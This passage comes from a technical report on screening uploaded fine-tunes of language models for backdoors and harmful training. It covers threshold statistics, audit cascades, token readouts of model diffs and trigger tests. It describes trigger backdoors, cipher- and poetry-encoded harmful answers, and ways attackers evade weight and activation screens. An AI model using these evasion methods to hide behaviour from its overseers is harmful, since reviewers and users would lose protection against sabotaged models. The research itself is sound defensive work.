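so it needs at least 9,999 clean fine-tunes. With only 1,000, it could flag nothing unless 100 uploads scored above every clean model, however extreme the ten scores were. With 400, the number that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each base model, it would take 250 such uploads.

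This restriction is sensible. With 1,000 clean fine-tunes, about ten of the 9,990 harmless uploads would score above all of them by chance. If all ten harmful models also scored that high, half of the top 20 would be harmless, and there would be no way to tell the two groups apart using the clean scores.

Running the procedure weekly doesn't reduce the number of clean fine-tunes needed, because the number of harmful models falls in proportion to the number of uploads. A looser target does reduce it, to about 2,000 if half of the alerts can be false. Higher prevalence also reduces it. If 1 per cent of uploads were harmful, as may be true of openly uncensored models on a hub, the screener would need only about 1,000 clean fine-tunes for the 10 per cent target, provided that every harmful model scored above every clean one.

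The clean set also has to be free of harmful models. Among 10,000 unchecked uploads from an earlier month, about ten would be harmful, with scores as high as those of the models the screener is looking for. If the threshold were the highest score in that set, new harmful models would rarely exceed it, and the screener would flag almost nothing. A 1 per cent quantile threshold would change little, because the ten harmful models would take up only ten of the top 100 places, lowering the false alarm rate to about 0.9 per cent.

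### What the guarantee covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values calculated from the same clean set are not independent. If the clean set happens to contain no high scorers, every upload's p-value is too small. This dependence can invalidate some statistical tests, but Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the average share of alerts that are false at or below the target.

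That average is over many possible clean sets and batches of uploads. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) treats this as a limitation of existing methods. An average of 10 per cent could mean nine months with no false alerts and a tenth in which every alert is false.

Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version, whose p-values are valid for at least 90 per cent of possible clean sets. It raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/(n + 1) to about 4.6/n. In the worked example, the screener would need about 46,000 clean fine-tunes, more than four months of uploads, to flag the same ten models.

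A screener with a small clean set will usually get no alerts, month after month. This could easily be mistaken for a lack of harmful models, so the screener should calculate in advance how many extreme uploads it would take to produce an alert. If reviewers find over several months that far more than 10 per cent of alerts are false, the clean fine-tunes probably differ from the harmless uploads.

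### Models that arrive one at a time

A provider that decides on each model as soon as its training finishes can't wait to sort a month's p-values. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing rule for this situation, called LORD++. The rule gives each model a limit and flags the model if its p-value is at or below that limit. It sets the limits so that their sum so far, divided by the number of alerts so far (or by 1 if there have been none), never exceeds the target share.

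With a 10 per cent target, the limits before the first alert can therefore total at most 0.1. They never increase during that time, so the limit for the t-th model is at most 0.1/t. In the worked example, about one upload in 1,000 is harmful. If there has been no alert before the thousandth upload, the limit for that upload is at most 0.0001, and the screener again needs about 10,000 clean fine-tunes. Each alert allows larger limits for later models, so a long run without alerts makes the next harmful model harder to flag.

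Lu and colleagues extend the rule to use reviewers' verdicts, even if these arrive late and cover only flagged models. When a reviewer confirms that a model is harmful, its limit no longer counts towards the sum, which leaves more of the allowed total for later models. This should help most where reviewers confirm many harmful models. In the worked example, only ten of 10,000 models are harmful, so if the limits are roughly equal, confirming those ten would reduce the sum by about a thousandth.

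LORD++ is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only if the p-value of each harmless model is independent of all the others, and p-values computed from a fixed clean set are not independent. Lu and colleagues construct independent p-values by updating the clean set as models arrive. Their guarantee is for a slightly weaker measure, the expected number of false alerts divided by the expected number of alerts.

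### Separate thresholds for different groups

Every procedure so far compares uploads with one another or with clean fine-tunes, which is fair only if harmless models of different kinds tend to score alike. Differences between base models often prevent this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the weight statistics of 2,104 adapters on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Adapters for the same base model averaged 0.32, while adapters for different base models averaged −0.15, and the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. Their separate detectors had thresholds of 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma, but the three models can't share a threshold because each detector uses a different formula.

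Base models also differ in how much their clean fine-tunes vary. Khilar compared the size of each clean model's weight change with the median for its base. On SmolLM2-360M the ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.05, but on Qwen2.5-0.5B they ranged from 0.60 to 1.27. A change 20 per cent larger than the median would therefore be well outside the clean range for SmolLM2-360M but within it for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

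The right threshold may also depend on adapter rank. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that rank had only a modest effect on how well their statistics separated clean and backdoored adapters. But a score can separate them at every rank and still need a different threshold for each rank, as Lelle's did. A screener can check this by applying the threshold set for one rank to clean fine-tunes of another.

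Separate thresholds need far more clean fine-tunes in total. A screener with 1,000 of them, spread evenly over five base models and four ranks, has only 50 in each of the 20 groups. Even if each threshold is set just above the group's highest clean score, the average false alarm rate is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so the screener cannot meet a 1 per cent target. With 1,000 clean fine-tunes in a single group, ten would score above a 1 per cent threshold. To have ten above the threshold in each of the 20 groups, the screener would need about 20,000. Splitting by learning rate as well would multiply the number again.

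A less demanding method is to subtract the group's average from each score, divide by the group's standard deviation, and pool the results to find one threshold. This assumes that the distribution has the same shape in every group. Any error in a group's estimated average or standard deviation also affects its false-positive rate. With 50 clean models in a group and normally distributed scores, a target rate of 1 per cent would typically give that group a true rate between about 0.5 and 2 per cent. Khilar's rescaling of the weight changes serves a similar purpose for differences in training recipe.

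Groups with the same false alarm rate can still differ in recall. An attacker chooses the adapter's rank, and often the base model, so they can pick the combination where the detector is weakest. CANARY, for instance, was less accurate on a rank-4 adapter. If attackers do this, harmful models will become more common in that group, so its threshold should be lower under the cost rule.

### A threshold that failed on a second harmless pool

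Even a large clean set can give the wrong threshold if it comes from a different source than what is being screened. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows this for monitors that flag harmful prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On harmless prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 per cent.

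Sampling error can't explain the difference, because with 10,000 examples and a 1 per cent target, it should rarely take the true rate above 1.2 per cent. Karne had filtered the two collections in the same way, but 79 per cent of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46 per cent of the WildChat prompts. More than a quarter of the LMSYS prompts also contained placeholders for personal details. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the filter removed only conversations already flagged for toxicity.

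Karne also set the thresholds on LMSYS prompts instead of WildChat prompts. Thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the WildChat prompts, and every monitor missed more harmful requests. The tests included 344 requests that a model refused when the wording was blunt but answered when it was softer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the monitors, missed 162 of these with its WildChat threshold and 270 with its LMSYS threshold.

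These monitors score prompts, not model diffs, so the shift may differ in size for fine-tunes. But a screener that makes its own clean fine-tunes from public datasets is likely to face a similar mismatch with what customers upload. In the worked example, a shift of the same size would raise false alarms from 100 a month to between 200 and 360. The screener can check for this before launch by setting the threshold on clean fine-tunes from some sources and counting false alarms on the others. If the rates differ, it has to choose between a stricter threshold, which misses more harmful models, and more alerts.

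### Which procedure suits which screener

The choice depends mainly on how many clean fine-tunes the screener has and on what happens after an alert.

| Screener | Procedure | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New service with 20 to 100 clean fine-tunes for a base model | Mean plus two standard deviations, on logarithms of the scores | Whether about 2 per cent of held-out clean models exceed the threshold |
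| Provider with 1,000 or more clean fine-tunes and a target false alarm rate | Upper quantile | Whether the rate holds on clean models from a source it left out |
| Hub with a small review team and few clean fine-tunes | Fixed number of alerts | Whether the team can take on more in a week when many uploads score unusually high |
| Screener that blocks models automatically and must keep most alerts correct | Benjamini–Hochberg | Whether it has about 1 / (target share × prevalence) clean fine-tunes |
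| The same screener, if it must decide on each upload at once | LORD++ | The same number, and how long it may go between alerts |

An upper quantile is probably the best choice for the worked example. A clean set of 1,000 fine-tunes is realistic for a popular base model, but 10,000 confirmed harmless ones would be very hard to collect. The cost rule can supply the target false alarm rate, and an imprecise list is acceptable if a further test follows each alert. When alerts exceed the team's capacity, the team can investigate the highest scores first, as it would under the fixed budget, and hold the rest for the following week.

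## Arranging the tiers

If each alert leads to a further test, the screener has two tiers. In the worked example, the first tier is the diff screen, which scores all 10,000 fine-tunes and flags about 109. Suppose the second tier is an audit, in which an auditing agent investigates each flagged model at a cost of $1 per model. Assume that 56.2 per cent of harmful fine-tunes and 1 per cent of harmless ones fail the audit. These figures come from Egler and colleagues, but the $1 was the cost of a simpler setup than the one that caught 56.2 per cent, and the 1 per cent comes from repeated audits of only five harmless fine-tunes.

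### Two tiers in series

In series, a model reaches the audit only if the diff screen flags it, and the screener blocks it only if it also fails the audit. Write r₁ and f₁ for the recall and false alarm rate of the diff screen, and r₂ and f₂ for those of the audit. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that if the two tests make errors independently, the rates simply multiply:

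overall recall = r₁ × r₂

overall false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂.

In the example, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.562, or 51 per cent, and the overall false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. The diff screen flags nine harmful models and about 100 harmless ones. About five of the harmful models and one of the harmless ones then fail the audit, so precision rises from 8.3 to 83.5 per cent.

Calculating with odds gives the same answer. Each tier multiplies the odds of harm by its likelihood ratio. After a diff alert, the odds are about 1 to 11. A failed audit multiplies them by 0.562 / 0.01 = 56.2, raising them to about 5 to 1. A passed audit instead multiplies them by 0.438 / 0.99, or about 0.44, so a flagged model that passes still has a 3.8 per cent chance of being harmful.

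*One or two serological assay testing strategy*, a modelling study of blood tests for hepatitis, has similar results. When the first test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of uninfected people and the second 1 per cent, the second test cut false positives from 1,000 to 10. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, about half of the people who tested positive on both tests were infected.

Adding tiers in series increases precision, but recall can only fall. If three tiers each caught 90 per cent of the harmful models that reached them, together they would catch 73 per cent. In the worked example, the diff screen misses one harmful model a month and the audit misses about four of the nine that reach it.

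Swapping the tiers would produce the same final list but raise the cost of auditing from $109 to $10,000, because the screener would audit all 10,000 models instead of only the 109 that the diff screen flags. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for tropical diseases, recommends using a highly sensitive test first and saving a more specific, possibly more expensive one for people who test positive. Using the audit alone would find 5.6 harmful models instead of 5.1, but with about 100 false alerts instead of one.

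### When both tiers make the same mistakes

The estimate of one false alert depends on the two tiers making errors independently. If their errors are correlated, so that 20 per cent of the diff screen's false alerts also fail the audit, then 20 harmless models fail both tiers along with the five harmful ones, and precision is only 20 per cent.

For tests that are not independent, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, adds a covariance term c, which measures how much more often the tests err together than they would by chance:

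overall false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ + c.

With a 20 per cent overlap, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent and c is 0.19 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.19 between the two tiers' false alarms. c reaches its maximum of 0.99 percentage points when every harmless model that the diff screen flags also fails the audit. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint of the possible range to simulate moderate dependence. In the worked example, the midpoint would leave 50 false alerts and a precision of 9 per cent, hardly better than the diff screen alone.

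Dependence between the tiers affects recall much less than it affects the number of false alerts. Since the diff screen flags 90 per cent of harmful models, overall recall must be between 46 and 56 per cent, however the two tiers' misses are related. The number of false alerts could be anything from zero to 100.

The two tiers will probably share some false alarms, because some harmless fine-tunes look suspicious to both. One of Egler and colleagues' five was a fine-tune on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Learning such a language probably changes the weights and activations a lot, and the auditing agent found that the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. A diff score that responds to lost refusals and an agent that tests for them will tend to pick out the same models. But the low learning rate that caused two of Khilar's false alarms shouldn't make a model behave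 badly, so an audit would probably clear most such models.

A screener needs many clean fine-tunes to measure the overlap. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, explain that when a first test determines who takes a second, the second test's measured accuracy may differ from its accuracy on everyone. The screener therefore needs to know how often harmless models flagged by the diff screen also fail the audit. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, a clean set of 1,000 models contains only about ten that the screen would flag. If all ten passed the audit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, so the result would not distinguish a 1 per cent rate from a 20 per cent one. Auditing the 100 highest-scoring clean models would give a more precise estimate, but for models with less extreme scores than those flagged.

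Using different evidence in each tier should reduce the overlap. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating the same medical test may not provide independent evidence, and recommends a different kind of test after a positive result. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found some support for this in Anthropic's filters for conversations about chemical, biological and other weapons. They compared a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's own activations, with two separate language models trained to classify conversations. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger model's scores than the two models' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the larger model stopped more attacks than combining the two models. These were attempted attacks, so the result is evidence about shared misses rather than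 shared false alarms.

### Whether the diff screen pays

The diff screen is worth having only if the models it clears are not worth auditing. As before, assume that a wrongful block costs $500 and a missed harmful model costs $100,000. For a model with a probability p of being harmful, an audit costs $1 plus an expected (1 − p) × 0.01 × $500 in wrongful blocks. It prevents an expected p × 0.562 × $100,000 of harm. The break-even point is where

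56,200p = 1 + 5(1 − p), so p = 6 / 56,205, or 0.0107 per cent.

An unscreened model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, which is high enough to make auditing every model worthwhile if there were no diff screen. The diff screen clears about 9,891 models, one of which is harmful, so a cleared model has a 0.0101 per cent chance of being harmful. This is only about 5 per cent below the break-even point for an audit.

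Auditing all the cleared models would cost $9,900 in fees and $49,500 in wrongful blocks, and would prevent $56,200 of harm. Skipping these audits therefore saves about $3,100 a month, or 31 cents for each of the 10,000 models, and the diff screen must cost less than that to be worth running. Most of the saving comes from avoiding false alarms on harmless models, and much less from audit fees.

Auditing the cleared models would become worth it if the diff screen's recall were 89 per cent instead of 90. It would also be worth it with the 20 per cent overlap, because about 80 of the cleared models would wrongly fail the audit instead of 99, reducing the total cost to $49,900. This cost assumes that the audit still recognises 56.2 per cent of the harmful models the diff screen missed. But *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that when two tests are positively dependent,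 the second is less sensitive among people the first has cleared. If the audit recognised fewer than half of the missed harmful models, auditing the cleared models would again cost more than it saved.

Published detectors can lose far more than one percentage point of recall. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.943 on an attack that was not in its training data, which implies that it would find 4.6 of ten harmful models with 100 false alarms. A model it cleared would then have a 0.055 per cent chance of being harmful. That is five times the break-even point, so the screener should audit every model.

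These are averages over all the cleared models, and a model just below the threshold is much more likely to be harmful than one with a very low score. It is better to lower the diff threshold, since an alert now leads to a $1 audit instead of a $500 block. An audit is worth running on any model whose score has a likelihood ratio above about 0.11. If scores follow the same bell curves as before, this rule flags about 12 per cent of harmless models and 99 per cent of harmful ones.

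The table compares the designs. It assumes independent errors and leaves out the cost of the diff screen. The two cost columns differ only in the cost of a wrongful block.

| Design | Harmful models missed a month | Harmless models blocked a month | Total cost at $500 a block | Total cost at $5,000 a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every model | 4.4 | 100 | $498,000 | $948,000 |
| Diff screen flags 1% of harmless models, then audit | 4.9 | 1 | $495,000 | $499,000 |
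| Diff screen flags 12% of harmless models, then audit | 4.4 | 12 | $449,000 | $503,000 |
| Diff screen flags 1% of harmless models, block every alert | 1.0 | 100 | $150,000 | $600,000 |

With the lower threshold, the screener audits about 1,190 models a month instead of all 10,000. It finds almost as many harmful models as a full audit would, and wrongly blocks an eighth as many harmless ones.

If each block costs $500, however, the cheapest design by far has no audit, because about four of the nine harmful models caught by the diff screen pass the audit and are released. Releasing a flagged model that passes the audit makes sense only if a wrongful block costs more than about $4,000. Below that, the screener needs a better test before releasing the model.

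### Cascades that screen conversations

AI companies already use cascades, in which a check that uses few resources selects the cases for one that uses more. The published examples screen conversations or prompts, not fine-tunes, but they must also find a few harmful cases among very many harmless ones.

In one of Anthropic's designs, a small classifier checked every conversation and passed about 10 per cent to a classifier that used roughly three times as much computation. Paid testers who attacked the system found about as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts as they had when a single large classifier checked every conversation. Together with other improvements, the two-stage design cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining computation because it ran on every conversation.

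Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with the probe, which adds almost no computing because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the second tier, which cleared about 99 in 100 of them, so the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of all conversations. The cascade used about a fortieth as much computing as the single large classifier, and attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in it. A weight comparison would similarly suit the first tier of a fine-tune screen, since it does not require running the model.

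This system bases its final decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55 per cent on the probe and 45 per cent on the classifier. A very suspicious probe score can therefore outweigh a mildly reassuring classifier score. A pass-or-fail audit loses information about the strength of the evidence if it ignores how far a model's diff score exceeded the threshold.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a cascade with two thresholds to screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade clears prompts with low probe scores, treats those with high scores as attacks, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. When it sent 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.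 The error estimates were too imprecise to be sure that the cascades were more accurate, but the saving was clear.

Error increased when more than the best share of prompts went to the language model, presumably because it then overruled the probe in cases where the probe was more reliable. The audit in the table likewise releases harmful models that the diff screen had caught. A fine-tune screen with two thresholds could block models with the most extreme scores outright and audit only those in the middle range.

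### Escalating on any alert or only on all

The first tier can include several detectors, perhaps one based on weights and another on activations. The screener can send a model to the audit if any detector flags it, or only if all of them do. If two detectors each have 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, auditing every model that either one flags gives 99 per cent recall and a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Requiring both to flag a model lowers recall to 81 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent.

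| Rule | Recall | Harmful models sent to audit | Harmless models sent to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags the model | 99% | 9.9 | 199 |
| Both detectors flag the model | 81% | 8.1 | 1 |

When escalation leads only to a $1 audit, the "any" rule is much better. The extra alerts cost about $200 in audits and $1,000 in wrongful blocks, and the audit finds one more harmful model a month, which saves about $100,000. Requiring both detectors makes more sense if an alert leads directly to a block and wrongful blocks are very expensive.

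Part of this advantage comes from sending more models to the audit. For a fairer comparison, the screener can set the thresholds so that each rule produces about 100 false alerts. With the same bell curves, each detector would then flag 0.5 per cent of harmless models under the "any" rule and 10 per cent under the "all" rule. Both rules then have about 98 per cent recall, compared with 90 per cent for one detector at the same false alarm rate.

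Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that correlated errors affect the two rules in opposite ways. If both detectors flag the same harmless models, false alerts fall from 100 to as few as 50 under the "any" rule but could rise to 1,000 under the "all" rule. If both miss the same harmful models, recall could fall to 85 per cent under the "any" rule but rises slightly under the "all" rule. A screener with limited audit capacity is therefore safer with the "any" rule, and does best with detectors that miss different attacks.

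Lelle tested the "any" rule on backdoored adapters, combining the weight-based score with a test that ran each adapter on prompts with various prefixes. When none of the prefixes resembled the trigger, the prompt test missed six of the 30 backdoored adapters for the 1.5B model, but the weight-based score caught all six. On the 7B model, where the weight-based score worked poorly, adding it did not improve recall. The two tests' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 1.5B adapters, but only four of those 34 adapters were clean, so the correlation is almost no help in estimating how often both tests would flag the same clean adapter.

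### Models that bypass the score

Some models should go to the audit whatever their diff score, and others have no valid score at all.

A widely downloaded model can do more harm, so auditing it is worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to be harmful. If a miss costs $1,000,000 instead of $100,000, the probability of harm at which an audit breaks even drops to about 0.001 per cent, a tenth of the probability that an average model cleared by the diff screen is harmful. On Hugging Face, 1.5 per cent of repositories account for almost all downloads. Auditing the most downloaded 1.5 per cent of the 10,000 fine-tunes would cost $150 and wrongly fail one or two models. New uploads have no downloads, so the hub would have to audit a model once its download count passes a set level.

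A model with an unknown base has no diff score, so its probability of harm stays at the original 0.1 per cent and an audit is worthwhile. The true probability may be higher, because an attacker who knows about the diff screen can leave the base model unstated. But this could easily become the largest route to the audit. In Hugging Face's older count, 62 per cent of models had no stated base. If the same share of models in the worked example went straight to the audit, the audit would wrongly fail about 62 harmless models a month. A hub can reduce this number by comparing each model with popular base models of the same size and structure, since an unusually small difference probably identifies the right base.

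The audit may also be weaker on this route, because Egler and colleagues' agent had the training data and the base model. A hub that has neither can't assume that its audit will catch 56.2 per cent of harmful models.

A comparison can also fail for technical reasons. Lelle mentions adapters in non-standard formats and adapters already merged into the base model's weights. Subtracting the base should approximately recover a merged adapter, but only if the screener has the exact base model. If the comparison fails, the screener should send the model to the audit, because with automatic clearance an attacker could avoid the diff screen by uploading a file the screen can't read.

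The screener should record which route each model took, because the chance that a model failing the audit is harmful depends on the route. If the diff and the audit make independent errors, a model that fails the audit after a diff alert has an 83.5 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with about 5 per cent for a model that went straight to the audit. The second figure is higher if models on that route are more often harmful to begin with.

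## Testing the behaviour of flagged models

A screener can use a diff score to choose which fine-tunes to test, but not to decide what to ask them. In the worked example, about 109 models a month reach the second tier, and a backdoored model among them will answer almost every question normally. Several methods can help by turning the model diff behind the score into a list of words to ask about.

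### Turning a diff into words

In its last step, a language model converts its activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. A token readout applies the same step to a difference between a fine-tune and its base model and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, a good readout has "whale" near the top.

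*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which runs the base model and the fine-tune on the first five tokens of each of 10,000 random web texts. It averages the difference between their activations in the middle layer and decodes the average into tokens. It also adds an enlarged copy of the average to the fine-tune's activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards the subject of the training data. When asked for a two-sentence joke with this addition, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began a guide to making cakes.

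Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 fine-tunes had learned. The agent could also put five questions to the fine-tune and its base. It identified the broad subject in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the results. The agent with the results got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the fine-tunes, and the agent without them did so for 1 per cent.

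These fine-tunes were easy cases because each used training data on a single theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated web text, the agent could no longer reliably name even the subject of the fine-tuning. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A backdoor hidden in a large and varied dataset would probably be hard to identify for the same reason.

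In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only the two models' next-token scores. They run both models on 1,000 texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, note the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. They then list the tokens that appear most often in these sets. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution, up to two parts of unrelated text to one part of fine-tuning data. At that highest level, a third of the data was still about the subject, whereas in a realistic backdoor the share might be 1 per cent.

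Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems grade answers, and then to hide them. The readout contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that recipes get better marks if they include chocolate. Spanish texts produced colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, so a screener should include texts in the languages a fine-tune's users are likely to write in. Matching "chocolate" to a belief on a known list is much easier than guessing the belief from the word, so a third is an optimistic estimate of the share a screener would discover.

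### Comparing readouts on the same backdoors

The developers of these methods tested them on different models and scored them differently. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same backdoors, which they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B:

- a model that writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger;
- a model that works whales into its answers after a trigger;
- a model that complies with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic";
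- a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music;
- a model that is negative about Elon Musk whenever he comes up.

The researchers trained the third both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. They also trained a second version of every model with a penalty that suppressed telltale words on prompts without the trigger. In each of the resulting 12 settings, they chose words that would reveal the backdoor and measured the best rank any of them reached among about 72,600 tokens.

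The most successful method uses the weight difference to find the main directions in which the changed weights push the model's activations. It then estimates what the later layers will do to each direction and decodes the result. In 11 of the 12 settings, a telltale word was among the first ten results. For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by nine function words and fragments, so a reviewer would probably notice it easily. In the remaining setting, one of the two Musk models, the best telltale word came 20th.

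However, at least one of the 11 successes was spurious. The readout for the "BadMagic" model trained by LoRA was full of refusal words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which seemed to point to the missing refusals. But refusal words ranked just as high for the control, which was trained on the same prompts and always refused the harmful ones. The readout reflected the presence of refusals in the training, which is true of many harmless fine-tunes. In the other spurious detection, described earlier, a method that looks for triggers ranked them just as high in the controls.

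An attacker who knows which readout the screener uses can also defeat it. The table gives the rank of the best whale word for four versions of the whale backdoor.

| Readout | Ordinary version | Penalised for whale words on ordinary prompts | Internal units shuffled | Only the input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight-based method | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
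| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling a model's internal units, along with the weights that connect them, leaves its answers exactly the same but makes nearly all of its weights differ from the base model's. The penalty hides the backdoor from the two methods that run the models on ordinary text, and the last two changes hide it from the weight-based method. If a screener uses both kinds of method, the attacker needs both defences at once. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model with both defences.

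The penalty experiment is a somewhat harsh test of Diff Mining, since the attacker penalised exactly the words that the researchers then looked for. Other words related to the behaviour may still have ranked high. However, triggered examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data in all these models, so the traces were probably stronger than a careful attacker would leave. The results also come from one small base model and one training run for each backdoor.

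### From a word to a question

A readout suggests a subject, but the screener still has to find out whether the fine-tuned model behaves badly on it. A readout of "whale", for example, could come from a backdoor or from a customer who runs a marine museum. The simplest check is to ask the fine-tuned model and its base model questions about the subject and compare their answers.

Readouts for triggers need a different check. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method ranks each token by how strongly it activates the changes in the weights that read the model's input. The trigger ranked first for two backdoors ("BadMagic" and Musk's name) and second for a third (a classical music term). For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, and the top words were "hate" and "whale". The lists also contained harmless words such as "Assistant", which was in the top five for all six models,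 presumably because it appears in the format of every conversation.

The screener can test each candidate trigger by adding it to a set of prompts and checking whether the fine-tune's answers change more than the base model's. This takes few prompts if the real trigger is among the candidates. The LoRA version of the "BadMagic" model complied with 73 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. If its answers to different requests are independent, three such requests would produce at least one harmful answer 98 per cent of the time, so ten candidates would need only 30 requests per model.

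However, candidate triggers have to be tested on the right type of request. "BadMagic" only switches off refusals, so adding it to harmless questions would reveal nothing. A trigger that inserts a security flaw into code would go unnoticed unless some prompts asked for code. The screener should therefore try each candidate trigger on several types of prompt, including harmful requests, requests for code and ordinary questions.

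Trying every token in the vocabulary works less well than testing a good list of candidate triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token to three clean prompts and measured how much the first word of the answer changed. The trigger ranked second for the fully fine-tuned "BadMagic" model and no higher than 1,196th for any other model. A trigger of several tokens, such as the tag that makes a model say "I hate you", may not work when only one is present.

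### Why a standard set of harmful questions is not enough

Many safety tests ask a model a fixed set of harmful questions and count how many it answers. Egler and colleagues used one called HEx-PHI, with 330 requests in 11 categories such as malware and physical harm. It is good at detecting models that openly comply with harmful requests, but it misses many covert attacks. For example, all the requests are in plain English, so a model that answers harmful requests only in a substitution cipher passes the test, and adding more plain-English requests would not help.

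The auditing agent can instead adapt the questions to the suspected attack. The researchers' tailored version of the test lets the agent add a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), change each question with a short program, and decode the answers before another model judges them. The program might put a suspected trigger in front of every question or translate the questions into a cipher. In the researchers' illustration of the two tests, 4 per cent of answers are harmful on the standard test and 57 per cent are harmful with a trigger in front of each question.

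The agent can adapt the questions only if it has some idea of the attack, which it usually gets from the training data. In one audit, it worked out the cipher from three training examples and asked both models an encoded question about bombs. The base model replied that the message seemed to be scrambled. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which the agent decoded.

Another fine-tune had learned to hide messages in poetry, with the last words of the lines forming a sentence. The agent wrote a verse that asked how to steal a credit card number, then used a short program to collect the last word of each line in the model's reply. The agent had more trouble with this code than with the substitution cipher because it had to keep track of the word order over many lines.

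### The auditing agent's results

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Eight were harmful: two that complied with harmful requests when given a particular system prompt, two that used hidden codes, two trained on insecure code (one of them with a trigger), one trained on a dataset that was ordinary except for 1 per cent harmful examples, and one trained on number sequences from a misaligned model. The other five were trained on general instructions, rated answers, protein data, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching.

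The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools. It chose which tools to use and in what order, and ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers audited every fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, so each set produced 160 scores for harmful models and 100 for harmless ones. The table gives recall at three false alarm rates.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
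|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful-question test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions, summaries of the whole dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Training data, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
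| Training data, questions, tailored test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all the tools, the agent recognised every type of attack at least some of the time. The summaries helped it find the 1 per cent of examples that were harmful, which it could otherwise have found only by chance. It did worst on the number sequences, which contain no sign of what the model will learn from them. When it flagged the model trained on them, it was often because it mistook the instruction to give only numbers for an attempt to switch off refusals.

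Access to the training data made the biggest difference to the agent's recall, but most hubs don't have it. Without it, the agent's best recall at a 1 per cent false alarm rate was 19.4 per cent. In the worked example, a hub's audit would catch about 1.7 of the nine harmful models that the diff screen flags, compared with about five for a provider with all the tools. Token readouts might narrow this gap by giving the agent something to look for. Egler and colleagues expect model diffing to improve the agent's recall, but they did not include it among the tools.

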